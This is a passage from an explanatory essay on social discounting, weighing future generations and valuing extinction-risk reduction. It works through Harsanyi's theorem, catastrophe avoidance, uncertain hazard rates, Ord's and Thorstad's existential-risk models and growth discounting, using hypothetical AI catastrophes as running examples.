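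To see why, suppose a fair coin decides between two prospects, P and Q. Everyone's expected utility is then halfway between what they would have under P and under Q. Social value is also an expected value, so the social value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of P and Q. Social value must therefore be a function of people's expected utilities that preserves halfway points. The only such functions that also rise whenever everyone gains are weighted sums, perhaps with a constant added, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

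This rules out most of the transformations φ that the theorem about certain outcomes allowed. Suppose that society ranks prospects by the expected sum of φ(u), and that a coin toss will give Ann a lifetime utility of either x or y without affecting anyone else. Her expected utility is (x + y)/2. By ex ante Pareto, a certain utility slightly above that level is better than the coin toss, and one slightly below it is worse. By continuity, the midpoint itself is exactly as good as the coin toss:

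φ((x + y)/2) = ½φ(x) + ½φ(y)

If this is true for every x and y, the graph of φ is a straight line. If φ were the square root instead, society would value a coin toss between 0 and 100 at 5, and a certain 30 at about 5.5. It would therefore give Ann a certain 30 over a coin toss with an expected value of 50, even though the choice affects no one else.

The result matters for discounting because a curved φ can give later people less weight when they are better off, much as pure time preference would. An appraiser who accepts ex ante Pareto and society's use of expected utility cannot use a curved φ, and can weight people only by their probability of existing. Harsanyi saw the theorem as a vindication of utilitarianism, but Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) point out in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* that it is equally an impossibility theorem for anyone who wants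 to give priority to the worse off.

But Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed population. Extending it to extinction requires assigning a utility to non-existence and counting a better chance of existing as a gain for the person. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson deny that it is a gain. A reader who agrees with them can accept the theorem for the victims of a hospital attack and still say that it doesn't settle how to weight people who might never be born.

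### When people hold different probabilities

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people disagree widely about AI risk. Suppose a contract between Ann and Bob depends on whether a new AI system is safe. If it is safe, Ann gains 10 units of utility and Bob loses 20. If it is unsafe, Bob gains 10 and Ann loses 20. Ann thinks the system is 90% likely to be safe, so she expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Bob thinks it is 10% likely to be safe, so he also expects to gain 7.

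If we apply ex ante Pareto using each person's own probabilities, the contract is an improvement. But total utility falls by 10 whether or not the system is safe. An appraiser who ranks certain outcomes by total utility must therefore reject the contract, even though both parties want it. Their agreement should carry little weight, because it depends on two beliefs that can't both be accurate.

The usual solution is to apply one set of probabilities to everyone. Fleurbaey and Zuber use the evaluator's best estimate and set aside the question of how to combine people's beliefs. At a probability of 50%, Ann and Bob each have an expected loss of 5, so ex ante Pareto rejects the contract too. Ex ante Pareto then protects people's interests as the evaluator estimates them, rather than what they would choose for themselves.

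Appraisers have to use their own probabilities for later generations, since people who don't yet exist have no beliefs to consult. Two appraisers can therefore agree about ethics and still use very different weights. If one gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving until 2226 and the other gives it 50%, the 10 million deaths count as 9 million for the first and 5 million for the second. When these chances are expressed as yearly discount rates of 0.05% and 0.35%, readers could easily mistake the difference for a disagreement about the value of future lives.

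### Discounting by more than the hazard

An impartial appraiser's views about outcomes that are certain don't imply that the appraiser may discount welfare only by the probability that people will exist, as a small example shows.

Suppose that generation 1 exists for certain and generation 2 exists with a probability of 0.9. Each has a utility of 1 if it exists. Society maximises the expected logarithm of total utility. The logarithm of a total T rises by about 1/T for each small unit added. There is a 10% chance that the total is 1 and a 90% chance that it is 2, so a small gain to generation 1 has a value of

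0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ½ = 0.55

per unit. The same gain to generation 2 has a value of 0.9 × ½ = 0.45, because it arises only if that generation exists. The second generation's weight relative to the first is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Extinction discounting would have made it 0.90.

When outcomes are certain, this rule ranks them as total utilitarianism does, because the logarithm rises whenever the total does. It therefore satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and the other axioms of the theorem against discounting. The additional discount comes from the rule's aversion to risk in the total. A gain to generation 1 helps even in the outcome where the world ends early and the total is lowest, whereas a gain to generation 2 occurs only when the total is already 2. The discount still doesn't depend on the date, so if an earlier group's existence were uncertain and a later group's were assured, the earlier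 group would get the weight of 0.82.

The rule violates ex ante Pareto. Suppose two people will certainly exist, and a single coin toss gives both of them a utility of 1 or both of them a utility of 4. Each has an expected utility of 2.5. The expected logarithm of the total is the same as for a certain total of 4, or 2 for each, so society would prefer a certain 2.1 for each, even though the coin toss gives both people a higher expected utility.

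The rule also makes the discount depend on the past. If people now dead had a total utility of 100, the possible totals are 101 and 102, and generation 2's relative weight rises from 0.82 to almost 0.90. The rule therefore satisfies independence of the utilities of the dead when outcomes are certain but violates it when they are uncertain. Including all of human history in the total would remove nearly all of the extra discounting.

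### Judging expected utilities or final results

There is a serious case for giving up part of the ex ante Pareto principle. An ex ante evaluation first works out each person's expected utility and then compares people. An ex post evaluation first judges how good each possible outcome would be, including how equal it is, and then takes the expectation. Fleurbaey and Zuber illustrate the difference with two prospects that depend on the toss of a fair coin.

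| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 1 |
| Opposite fates | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5 in both prospects, so the two prospects are equally good when evaluated ex ante. Someone who cares about inequality in the final result will prefer the prospect in which Ann and Bob share the same fate, because the alternative always leaves one of them with everything and the other with nothing.

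In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2010) recommends a class of ex post rules based on the equally distributed equivalent, the level of utility that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it. The appraiser calculates this level for each outcome and then takes the expected value. If φ is the square root, the equivalent of 0 and 1 is the square of the average of their square roots, or 0.25. Opposite fates are therefore worth 0.25 and the shared fate 0.5.

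Fleurbaey limits ex ante Pareto because people who take risks don't know the final result, so their agreement has less authority than it would under certainty. His rules keep the principle when nothing is uncertain or when everyone shares the same risk equally, but drop it when a risk creates inequality. Under the square-root version, a shared 30% chance of utility 1 is worth 0.3, so it ranks above opposite fates, even though opposite fates would give Ann and Bob each a 50% chance.

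Such rules can make one person's choices depend on how well off someone unaffected by them is. Fleurbaey and Zuber give the example of Robinson deciding whether to climb a tree while Friday is on the other side of the island. Suppose society maximises the expected utility of whoever is worse off. Robinson can stay on the ground with a utility of 4, or climb and have an even chance of 10 or 0. If Friday's utility is 5, the expected minimum is 2.5 if Robinson climbs and 4 if he stays on the ground, so he should stay. If Friday's utility is 20, climbing raises the expected minimum from 4 to 5, so Robinson should climb.

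Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore ask what happens if the ranking must ignore unaffected people. They can't apply this requirement to everyone. In both rows of the table, Bob gets 0 on heads and 1 on tails. If he instead got 1 on heads and 0 on tails in both rows, Ann's outcome would match his in the second row instead of the first, and an egalitarian's preference between the rows would reverse. So they apply the requirement only to people who face no risk, which includes the dead. Their rules must then be either utilitarian or multiplicative. One multiplicative rule, for positive utilities, maximises the expected value of the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of all n people's utilities). Multiplicative rules permit strong aversion to inequality only if utilities stay within a restricted range.

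Using an equally distributed equivalent also affects the weight on later people. Fleurbaey and Zuber's work on discounting shows that this weight can depend on inequality, population size and overall welfare, as well as on the probability that the later people exist. Suppose two generations each have utility 1, and the second again exists with a probability of 0.9. Its relative weight is 0.82 rather than 0.9, because a gain to one of two people raises the equivalent by only half as much as a gain to a single person. But if generation 2 would have a utility of only 0.25, the square-root version gives it a weight of 1.54. An appraiser using this rule would put more weight on people living under a future AI-run dictatorship than on people today, even though the later people may never exist.

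### Catastrophe avoidance

A preference for catastrophe avoidance also departs from ex ante Pareto, but in the other direction. Ralph Keeney defined it in 1980 as preferring an accident that kills few people to a less likely accident that kills more, when expected deaths are equal. Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, apply the idea to human extinction. They noticed that economists who justify discounting by extinction risk need alarming probabilities to reach the rates they use. At a hazard of 5% a year, humanity will probably disappear within 14 years, and at 1% a year its chance of lasting more than 69 years is less than half.

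In their model, each generation lives for one period, non-existence has a utility of zero, and the world ends at an unknown but finite date. They require anonymity for outcomes that are certain, and they extend independence of the utilities of the dead to prospects. They apply ex ante Pareto only to independent risks, as when each person tosses their own coin. This excludes risks that everyone shares, such as a single coin toss that decides everyone's fate, an ecological disaster or the end of the world.

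If society and individuals both maximise expected utility, these requirements leave two kinds of rule. One is the expected sum of utilities. The other is the expected value of

[1 − (1 − εu_1) × (1 − εu_2) × …] / ε

where ε is a number other than zero, with every εu below 1. When risks are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, so only each person's expected utility matters and ex ante Pareto holds. When people share a risk, the rule also takes account of how their fates are connected. A positive ε produces catastrophe avoidance, and a negative ε produces what Keeney called risk equity, a preference for people to share the same fate. If ex ante Pareto applies to all risks, only the sum remains.

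With ε = 0.5 and two generations at utility 1, the value is 1 if only the first exists and 1.5 if both do. A small gain is worth 0.55 per unit to generation 1 and 0.45 per unit to generation 2, so the relative weight is 0.82, as under the logarithm. This time past generations don't affect the result, because adding one multiplies both per-unit values by the same factor. With ε = −0.5, the relative weight is about 0.93, so risk equity discounts by less than the hazard.

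| What society maximises | Weight of generation 2 | What an appraiser gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total utility | 0.90 | Extra priority for the worse off |
| Expected sum of square roots | 0.90 | Ex ante Pareto |
| Expected average utility | 0.82 | Existence independence |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 0.82 | Ex ante Pareto when risks create inequality |
| Expected logarithm of the total | 0.82 | Ex ante Pareto, and independence of the dead for prospects |
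| Catastrophe avoidance (ε = 0.5) | 0.82 | Ex ante Pareto for shared risks |
| Risk equity (ε = −0.5) | 0.93 | Ex ante Pareto for shared risks |

If the world can continue indefinitely, with the same hazard h and the same utility u in every period, Bommier and Zuber's rule discounts welfare at a rate of

h + (1 − h)εu

per period. Extinction discounting is the case where ε is zero. When ε is positive, the rate doesn't fall to zero as the hazard does. Their explanation is that a smaller hazard makes the end of the world less likely but also more costly when it happens, because the expected number of generations is about 1/h. The two effects offset each other. The planner especially wants to avoid a future in which few people ever live, and those few have sacrificed their resources for successors who never arrive.

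The discount rate generally rises with utility. Bommier and Zuber obtain a constant rate by assuming that the difference between existing and not existing is far larger than the difference between a good life and a poor one. They accept that this assumption is disputable, because some lives may be worse than never existing.

Fleurbaey has pointed out a drawback of catastrophe avoidance, which is that it favours inequality in the final outcome. Suppose Ann and Bob share a 55% chance of both getting utility 1, and otherwise both get nothing. With ε = 0.5, the rule values this at 0.825. It assigns a value of 1 to a lottery in which exactly one of them gets utility 1, whichever one it is. The planner would therefore choose to make certain that one of them gets nothing, although each would have a better chance under the shared risk. By the same reasoning, the planner would ensure that one of the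 last two generations lives rather than accept an even chance that both exist or neither does. Bommier and Zuber cite evidence that many people want to avoid catastrophes on the scale of the end of the world, but they also find risk equity ethically appealing and don't choose between the two.

### One discount rate, different values for survival

Catastrophe avoidance and pure time preference can produce the same discount rate but very different decisions about extinction. Suppose every generation has a utility of 1, the hazard is 0.1% per period, and a measure available now would reduce the chance of the world ending before the next period by one in a million. The table shows how much of its own utility the present generation should be willing to give up for this measure under extinction discounting, under catastrophe avoidance with ε = 0.01, and under extinction discounting plus a pure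 time preference of about 1%.

| Rule | Discount rate on welfare | Largest worthwhile sacrifice (millionths of a unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction discounting | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Catastrophe avoidance, no time preference | 1.1% | 990 |
| Extinction discounting with time preference | 1.1% | 90 |

Under extinction discounting, the future has an expected utility of 1,000 if the next generation exists, so a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance that it exists is worth a sacrifice of 1,000 millionths by the present generation. Time preference reduces the future's value to about 90. Catastrophe avoidance also values it at about 90, but gives a small change in the present generation's utility a weight of only 0.09, because in most outcomes many other generations live as well. Dividing the future's value by this weight brings the worthwhile sacrifice back to 990 millionths. A planner who uses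 catastrophe avoidance therefore discounts at 1.1% but would sacrifice almost as much to prevent extinction now as someone who discounts at 0.1%.

Economists can't necessarily tell which of these attitudes a society has by watching its economy. *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2015) compares standard discounted utility with a risk-averse rule that has no time preference, in a model of growth and pollution. If pollution brings no risk of collapse, either rule can account for the same economy. A government that inferred a ρ of 1% from saving behaviour and used it to value survival could therefore be wrong by a factor of eleven.

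For harms that leave humanity in existence, catastrophe avoidance works much like pure time preference. If each period is a year, the 10 million deaths in 200 years count as about 1.1 million under it, compared with 8.2 million under extinction discounting. Catastrophe avoidance also favours immediate over lasting protection. If a measure lowered the hazard by the same small amount in every future period, most of its benefit would come late, so extinction discounting would justify about eleven times the sacrifice that catastrophe avoidance does.

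## How the relevant probabilities change with time

Extinction discounting turns a moral question about later people into a factual one about their chance of existing. Appraisers usually estimate that chance using a single yearly percentage. This assumes that the risk of extinction is the same every year, that they know how large it is, and that the policy under review cannot change it. In practice, the percentage also tends to include probabilities unrelated to extinction.

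### Three probabilities in one rate

Suppose a government can adopt a safeguard today against the AI system that may cause 10 million deaths in 200 years. The number of deaths it can expect to prevent depends on three probabilities:

- that people will exist in 2226 to be harmed
- that the harm will occur if they do exist and nobody prevents it
- that a safeguard adopted today will still be working then

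Say that extinction from causes other than AI has a yearly hazard of 0.1%, which gives people an 82% chance of existing in 2226. If they exist, the AI system has a 2% chance of killing 10 million of them, and a working safeguard would cut that to 1%. But each year there is also a 1% chance that the safeguard lapses for good, because a government repeals it or new technology makes it obsolete. This leaves a 13% chance that it still works after 200 years. The expected number of deaths prevented is

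10,000,000 × 0.82 × 0.01 × 0.13 ≈ 11,000

An appraiser could reach the same figure by discounting 100,000 expected deaths at 1.1% a year. But only 0.1 percentage points of that rate come from the chance that nobody will be alive. The rest comes from the chance that the safeguard lapses, which a government can reduce, for instance by funding a permanent inspectorate. If the safeguard never lapsed, it would prevent about 82,000 expected deaths.

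Public finance has a similar distinction. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), a consultancy's review of the social discount rate, separates three risks: that managers run a particular project badly, that the project's benefits rise and fall with the economy, and that society fails to survive the year, which it calls "catastrophic" risk. A general discount rate that included the risk of bad management would penalise well-run projects too.

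Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on the earlier events. Suppose humanity is equally likely to turn out careful or careless with technology. If it is careful, it has a 90% chance of lasting until 2226 and, if it lasts, a 1% chance of suffering the harm. If it is careless, these chances are 30% and 5%. The average chance of lasting is 60% and the average chance of harm is 3%, which multiply to 1.8%. The correct figure is 1.2%, because humanity is careful in most of the futures in which it lasts.

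In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit argued that remoteness in time differs from improbability, a point he and Cowen also made in their 1992 chapter. Predictions about later centuries are often less reliable, but that is no reason to think a death matters less if it does occur then. Parfit's example is radiation escaping from a nuclear site. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year outweighs about 285 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit wrote "more than a billion", which would take about 425 years.) People might accept such a ratio because they expect medicine to have found a remedy by then. They are then claiming that the later deaths are hundreds of millions of times less likely, and others can ask for evidence of that.

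Parfit also objected that probability does not fall by a fixed percentage each year, and that some predictions are more likely to be true the further into the future they apply. Small groups are more likely to be able to afford a dangerous AI capability in 2076 than in 2030. An appraiser who discounts for time gives this harm less weight in later years, even though it is more likely then.

### When a hazard gives exponential discounting

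If h_t is the hazard in year t, the probability that people survive for t years is

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_t)

Each year, the weight on welfare falls by that year's hazard. Exponential discounting requires the same percentage fall every year, so it is correct only if the hazard never changes.

A constant hazard rate that gives the right chance of survival to one date can be badly wrong for other dates. For example, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving 200 years if the hazard is always 0.1% a year, or if it is 1% a year for twenty years and zero afterwards. But the chance of surviving the first twenty years is 98% in the first case and 82% in the second, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37% in the first case and still 82% in the second.

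Even when the hazard is constant, small differences in it become very large over long periods.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.0043% |

The Stern Review used the lower figure, 0.1% a year, which was an assumption and not a statistical estimate. The Review calculated that a yearly rate of 1.5%, read as a risk of extinction, would give humanity a 78% chance of dying out within a century, which Stern considered implausibly high. At 0.1%, the chance is just under 10%. The Review conceded that even this seemed high, since humanity would hardly have lasted so long if it had always faced such a danger. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began, is about 1 in 22,000. The figure therefore makes sense only as a guess about dangers that people have created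 recently.

HM Treasury's annual 1.0% for catastrophic risk would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century if it covered only extinction. But Oxera includes significant political events in the category as well as meteorites. A revolution might destroy the returns on a public investment and leave the population alive. The 1.0% may therefore be reasonable for appraising a railway, but it is too high as an estimate of the chance that nobody will be alive for an AI system to harm.

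### When the hazard is unknown

Nobody knows which of the two hazards in the table is closer to the truth. If an appraiser thinks that 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is the average of the two survival probabilities, which is half of 37% plus half of almost nothing, or about 18%. A constant hazard of 0.17% would give the same result. Averaging the hazards instead and discounting at 0.55% would wrongly give a 0.4% chance.

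The next table shows how the equivalent constant hazard falls over longer time horizons. The last column gives the probability that the true hazard is 0.1%, given that people have survived that long.

| Years from now | Chance of survival | Equivalent constant hazard | Chance that the hazard is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 0.45% | 71% |
| 200 | 48% | 0.37% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.17% | 99.99% |
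| 10,000 | 0.002% | 0.11% | almost 100% |

The equivalent rate falls because most futures with a high hazard end early. If anyone is alive in 3026, the hazard was almost certainly the low one. With even odds between the two hazards, the 10 million deaths in 200 years count as much as 4.8 million deaths today. Discounting at the average rate of 0.55% gives 3.3 million.

The economist Martin Weitzman made the corresponding argument about interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, calls it a celebrated argument for an effective rate that declines over time. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The discount rate is not zero* cites it in a debate about extinction risk. Applying the argument to interest rates requires further assumptions about what people do with their money,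 while applying it to hazards requires only the ordinary rule for averaging probabilities.

With a wider range of possible hazards, the weight may not fall exponentially. A comment in another forum discussion, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, starts with a constant but unknown risk per century that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 after one century and 1/11 after ten. With a known risk of 50% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 1/1,024. Each century survived is evidence that the risk was low to begin with. This reasoning assumes that the risk is constant, and surviving this century is weak evidence about the next if new technologies keep creating new dangers.

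A rate that declines for this reason does not cause the reversals in Cowen's waste-disposal example, because the weights are tied to calendar dates, not to distances from the present. In 2126, an appraiser who had learned only that humanity was still alive would put the current hazard at about 0.36% and would have no reason to return to 0.55%. The years 2226 and 3026 would have the same relative weights as they did in 2026, so the appraiser would have no reason to abandon an earlier plan.

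### Counting a risk twice and holding it fixed

Analysts can easily count the same risk twice, once in the list of possible outcomes and again in the discount rate. Multiplying the 10 million deaths by the 82% chance that people will exist gives 8.2 million. Discounting that result at 0.1% a year for extinction risk counts the risk again and lowers the figure to 6.7 million. If the risk is 1% a year, the correct figure is 1.3 million, and double counting lowers it to about 180,000.

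The risk that a measure is meant to reduce can be counted twice, once in the discount rate and once among the possible outcomes. Suppose AI and all other causes each add 0.1% a year to the hazard of extinction. The total hazard is 0.2% a year, so expected survival is 1/0.002 = 500 years. If an appraiser discounts at 0.2% and also lists extinction by AI among the possible outcomes, the effective hazard rises to 0.3% and expected survival falls to 333 years. The Stern Review avoided this double counting by leaving climate change out of the 0.1% a year it used for extinction risk.

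Suppose a measure would permanently remove the risk from AI. The annual hazard would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, and expected survival would double from 500 to 1,000 years. If welfare is the same every year, expected future welfare also doubles. But an appraiser who treats 0.2% as a fixed discount rate will find no benefit, as in the earlier example with three generations.

Even if an appraiser updated the hazard, a positive ρ would hide most of the gain. With a pure time preference of 0.5%, the future is worth about 144 years of present welfare without the measure and 168 with it, an improvement of 17% instead of 100%.

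### What removing one century's risk is worth

Few measures could lower the hazard forever. In a simple model, a measure that works only for a limited time has a surprisingly low maximum value. Ord (2014) presented this model in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* to show that reducing existential risk could have large but not overwhelming value. Existential risks include extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, but Ord models them all as extinction.

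Let v be the value of a century of human life and H the probability of extinction in each century. Both stay the same forever, and a century counts only if people survive it. Let V be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. If people survive the century, they gain v and then face a future exactly like the one they faced before, which is worth V again. So

V = (1 − H) × (v + V)

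Solving this gives v + V = v/H, which is what surviving the present century is worth. A measure that removes all of this century's risk, and leaves later risks alone, raises the chance of survival by H. Its value is therefore

H × v/H = v

Removing one century's risk is worth one century of welfare, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is greater, removing it eliminates more danger, but the future it protects will probably be shorter, and these effects cancel exactly. The table gives values in centuries of welfare.

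| Risk per century | Surviving this century | Removing all of its risk | Lowering its risk by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 2% | 50 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 1 | 0.5 |

The philosopher David Thorstad, who develops the model in *High risk, low reward*, points to the last column. Many people who think humanity is in great danger also think that reducing the danger is astronomically valuable. If the risk is constant, the first belief counts against the second, because the same reduction in percentage points is worth a hundredth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%.

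A century of welfare for the 8 billion people now alive is 800 billion years of life, so removing a thousandth of this century's risk would be worth 800 million of those years. That could justify a large budget. But the model rules out the claim that any reduction, however tiny, outweighs everything else people could do. Thorstad gives the example of removing a trillionth of the risk, which would be worth less than one year of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. He also thinks the result reduces the need for controversial forms of discounting, since a high constant risk already limits how much people could be obliged to do for the distant future.

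It is hard to escape the limit by assuming that measures last longer. Eliminating the risk for N centuries is worth only N centuries of welfare, and cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%. Assuming that value grows makes more difference. If it grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century at a risk of 20% and 50 centuries at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5 and almost 50,000 centuries, so very high values still depend on the risk being low.

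### Whether the danger will pass

Ord replies that the risk will not stay constant. *The discount rate is not zero* reports that in his book *The Precipice* (2020) he discounts only by a "catastrophe rate", the total of natural and human-made risks, which changes over time. He believes that the present is unusually dangerous and that humanity will be much safer if it survives the next century or few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

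Suppose the risk is H for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level L. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − H)^N] + f × H × (1 − H)^(N−1) × v × (1 − L)/L

The part of the formula before the plus sign is the welfare gained during the dangerous period, which never exceeds f × v. The rest is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, a safe future is worth 999 centuries. A measure that removes a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of reaching that future by 1.6 percentage points, so it is worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century under a constant risk.

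Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk under different assumptions, measuring it in centuries of welfare.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 5 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 |

Reducing the current risk has high value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. A person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should spend heavily on surviving it. If the same daily chance lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would have more reason to enjoy the time left.

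Whether the hypothesis is true is mostly an empirical question, and Thorstad doubts the arguments for it that he examines. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either has now. Thorstad estimates that the risk would have to fall by far more than this could explain. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, this can eventually push the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the greatest fears are about new technology, and that governments have good reasons to leave one another to pay for global safety.

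Forecasts offer limited support for a temporary peak. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) derives yearly risks from a tournament on existential risk, in which specialists and experienced forecasters estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The specialists' answers imply a yearly risk of 0.18% until 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% from 2050 to 2100. The forecasters' answers imply a nearly constant risk of 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05% over the same periods. Clancy considers this weak evidence, because most of the changes are much smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the median answers and only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity. A pandemic of that size would also fall far short of extinction.

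Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, perhaps by bringing civilisation under the control of one body able to manage every other risk. This may be the most important version of the hypothesis for measures on AI. However, a body with that much power could also become the lasting dictatorship that others fear.

The hypothesis that risk will fall after a dangerous period can matter even if it is improbable. Suppose an appraiser gives a 10% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, which is seventeen times its value under the constant risk. The constant-risk figure would be a good approximation only if doubts like Thorstad's reduced the hypothesis's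 probability to well below 1%.

### Fading predictability

Even if people exist in 2226 and an AI system threatens them, an appraiser today may have no idea whether a particular measure will help them. Clancy accounts for this ignorance in his study of whether faster science is worth the danger of new bioweapons. He assumes that past trends are a useful guide as long as the world stays in its current "epistemic regime", and that each year it has a constant probability p of staying there. The world might leave the regime through explosive growth driven by AI, extinction caused by AI, nuclear war, or any other change that makes the effects of policy impossible to forecast.

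Let n(t) and u(t) be the number of people and their utility in year t if the regime has lasted, and let m(t) and w(t) be the corresponding figures if it has ended. Expected total utility is the sum over all years of

p^t × n(t) × u(t) + (1 − p^t) × m(t) × w(t)

Clancy assumes at first that the policy affects neither p nor anything that happens after the regime ends. The part of the formula with m(t) and w(t) is then the same with and without the policy, so it drops out of the comparison. Only the policy's effect within the regime remains, weighted by p^t. This weighting would disappear if the appraiser could predict the later effects, so it is not pure time preference, though it looks like it.

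If the chance of leaving the regime is 2% a year, the 10 million deaths in 200 years count as about 176,000. The victims may be just as likely to exist as before, and their deaths would be just as bad. The smaller number is how many lives the appraiser can still expect the measure to save. Discounting again for extinction would be a mistake, because the 2% already includes extinction as one way the regime can end.

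The method assumes that the policy has no expected effect once the regime ends. This requires an appraiser to have no more reason to expect help than harm, which ignorance alone does not guarantee. The assumption is plausible for the distant effects of a slightly higher income, but much less plausible for a measure that changes how the regime ends. Preventing an AI system from causing extinction in ten years has a large and foreseeable effect on every later year, even if nobody can describe those years in detail. Clancy drops the assumption when he turns to extinction, and his results change. In one version of his model, using the specialists' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare.

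Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) presents a model better suited to such cases. In this model, a measure makes it more likely that the world is in a good state, such as one with a surviving civilisation, rather than a bad one. Later events can nullify this difference, because the good state may end for an unrelated reason or the world may reach it without the measure.

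Suppose a measure lowers the chance that an AI-run dictatorship takes power now from 2% to 1%. Each year, an existing dictatorship has a 1% chance of collapsing, and a free society has a 0.5% chance of falling to a new one. The measure's effect on the probability of living under a dictatorship starts at one percentage point and shrinks by 1.5% a year, the sum of the two chances, to 0.22 points after a century and 0.05 after two. Even if dictatorships could never collapse, the effect would still fade, because a free society might later fall to one anyway. Humanity cannot return from extinction, so the effect of preventing it fades only as fast as humanity would later die out from other causes, unless another civilisation would eventually have taken humanity's place.

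Tarsney reaches mixed conclusions. If the aim is simply to maximise expected value, the case for trying to influence the very distant future looks strong. But on some plausible views about the world, it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. The averaging of uncertain hazards explains why. Suppose an appraiser is 99% confident that nullifying events occur at a rate of 1% a year, and gives a 1% chance to a rate of one in a million. The expected duration of the measure's effect is

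0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,100 years

About 99% of this comes from the possibility the appraiser considers 1% likely. If the appraiser dismisses that possibility as too speculative, the remaining effect lasts about a century.

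## Growth, returns on capital and the official discount rates

A government could reject pure time preference and still discount heavily. HM Treasury's long-used rate of 3.5% would still have been 3.0% without pure time preference, mostly because of growth. Many economists also defend discounting on the grounds that money invested now would grow. Both reasons are sound for some harms, but an appraiser has to check whether they apply to a catastrophe that kills people or leaves them poor.

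### Pounds and lives in a richer future

The growth term, ηg, gives money less weight as people get richer. If η is 1, then after 200 years of 2% growth a pound adds 1/52 as much welfare as a pound does now. Preventing £1 billion of damage to buildings in 2226 is therefore worth about £19 million today, even though the appraiser counts everyone's welfare equally.

This reasoning extends to deaths only if the money value of a life stays the same while incomes grow. Suppose an appraiser values preventing a death at £2 million, both today and in 2226. Discounting the later sum at 2% a year reduces it to £38,000. But people who are 52 times as rich will give up far more money to avoid dying, because each pound matters less to them. If a life involves the same welfare as before and η is 1, the value of preventing a death rises to £105 million in 2226. Discounting that at 2% a year brings it back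 to £2 million, so the growth term cancels out.

HM Treasury gets the same result by leaving growth out of its health discount rate. Freeman and Groom would prefer departments to convert each year's health effects into money, using a value that rises over time, and then discount that money at the same rate as everything else. With a discount rate of 3.5% and values rising by 2% a year, the two methods give nearly identical results. With their recommended rate of 3% and the same 2% rise, the weight on a life falls by only about 1% a year.

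The second method makes the assumption visible, but it can also lead an appraiser to discount lives unintentionally. Freeman and Groom recommend an η of 1.25 and growth of 1.5%. Over 200 years, people then become 20 times as rich, and the welfare from an extra pound falls to about 1/41 of its present level. If the value of a life rises only in proportion to income, it increases 20-fold when it should increase 41-fold, and a death in 2226 counts for about half as much as one today. The review recommends further work on how willingness to pay for health changes with income, and over long periods that estimate could matter more than the headline rate.

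### When the catastrophe makes people poorer

The growth term becomes negative if later people are poorer, which could happen if an AI catastrophe destroyed power grids, factories and trade. If consumption in 2226 is half its present level, growth will have averaged −0.35% a year. With η at 1 and ρ at zero, the discount rate is also −0.35%, so £1 in 2226 does as much good as £2 now.

Such an outcome can dominate an appraisal even if it is unlikely. Say there is a 95% chance that people in 2226 are 52 times as rich as today and a 5% chance that they are half as rich. A pound that arrives in either case is worth

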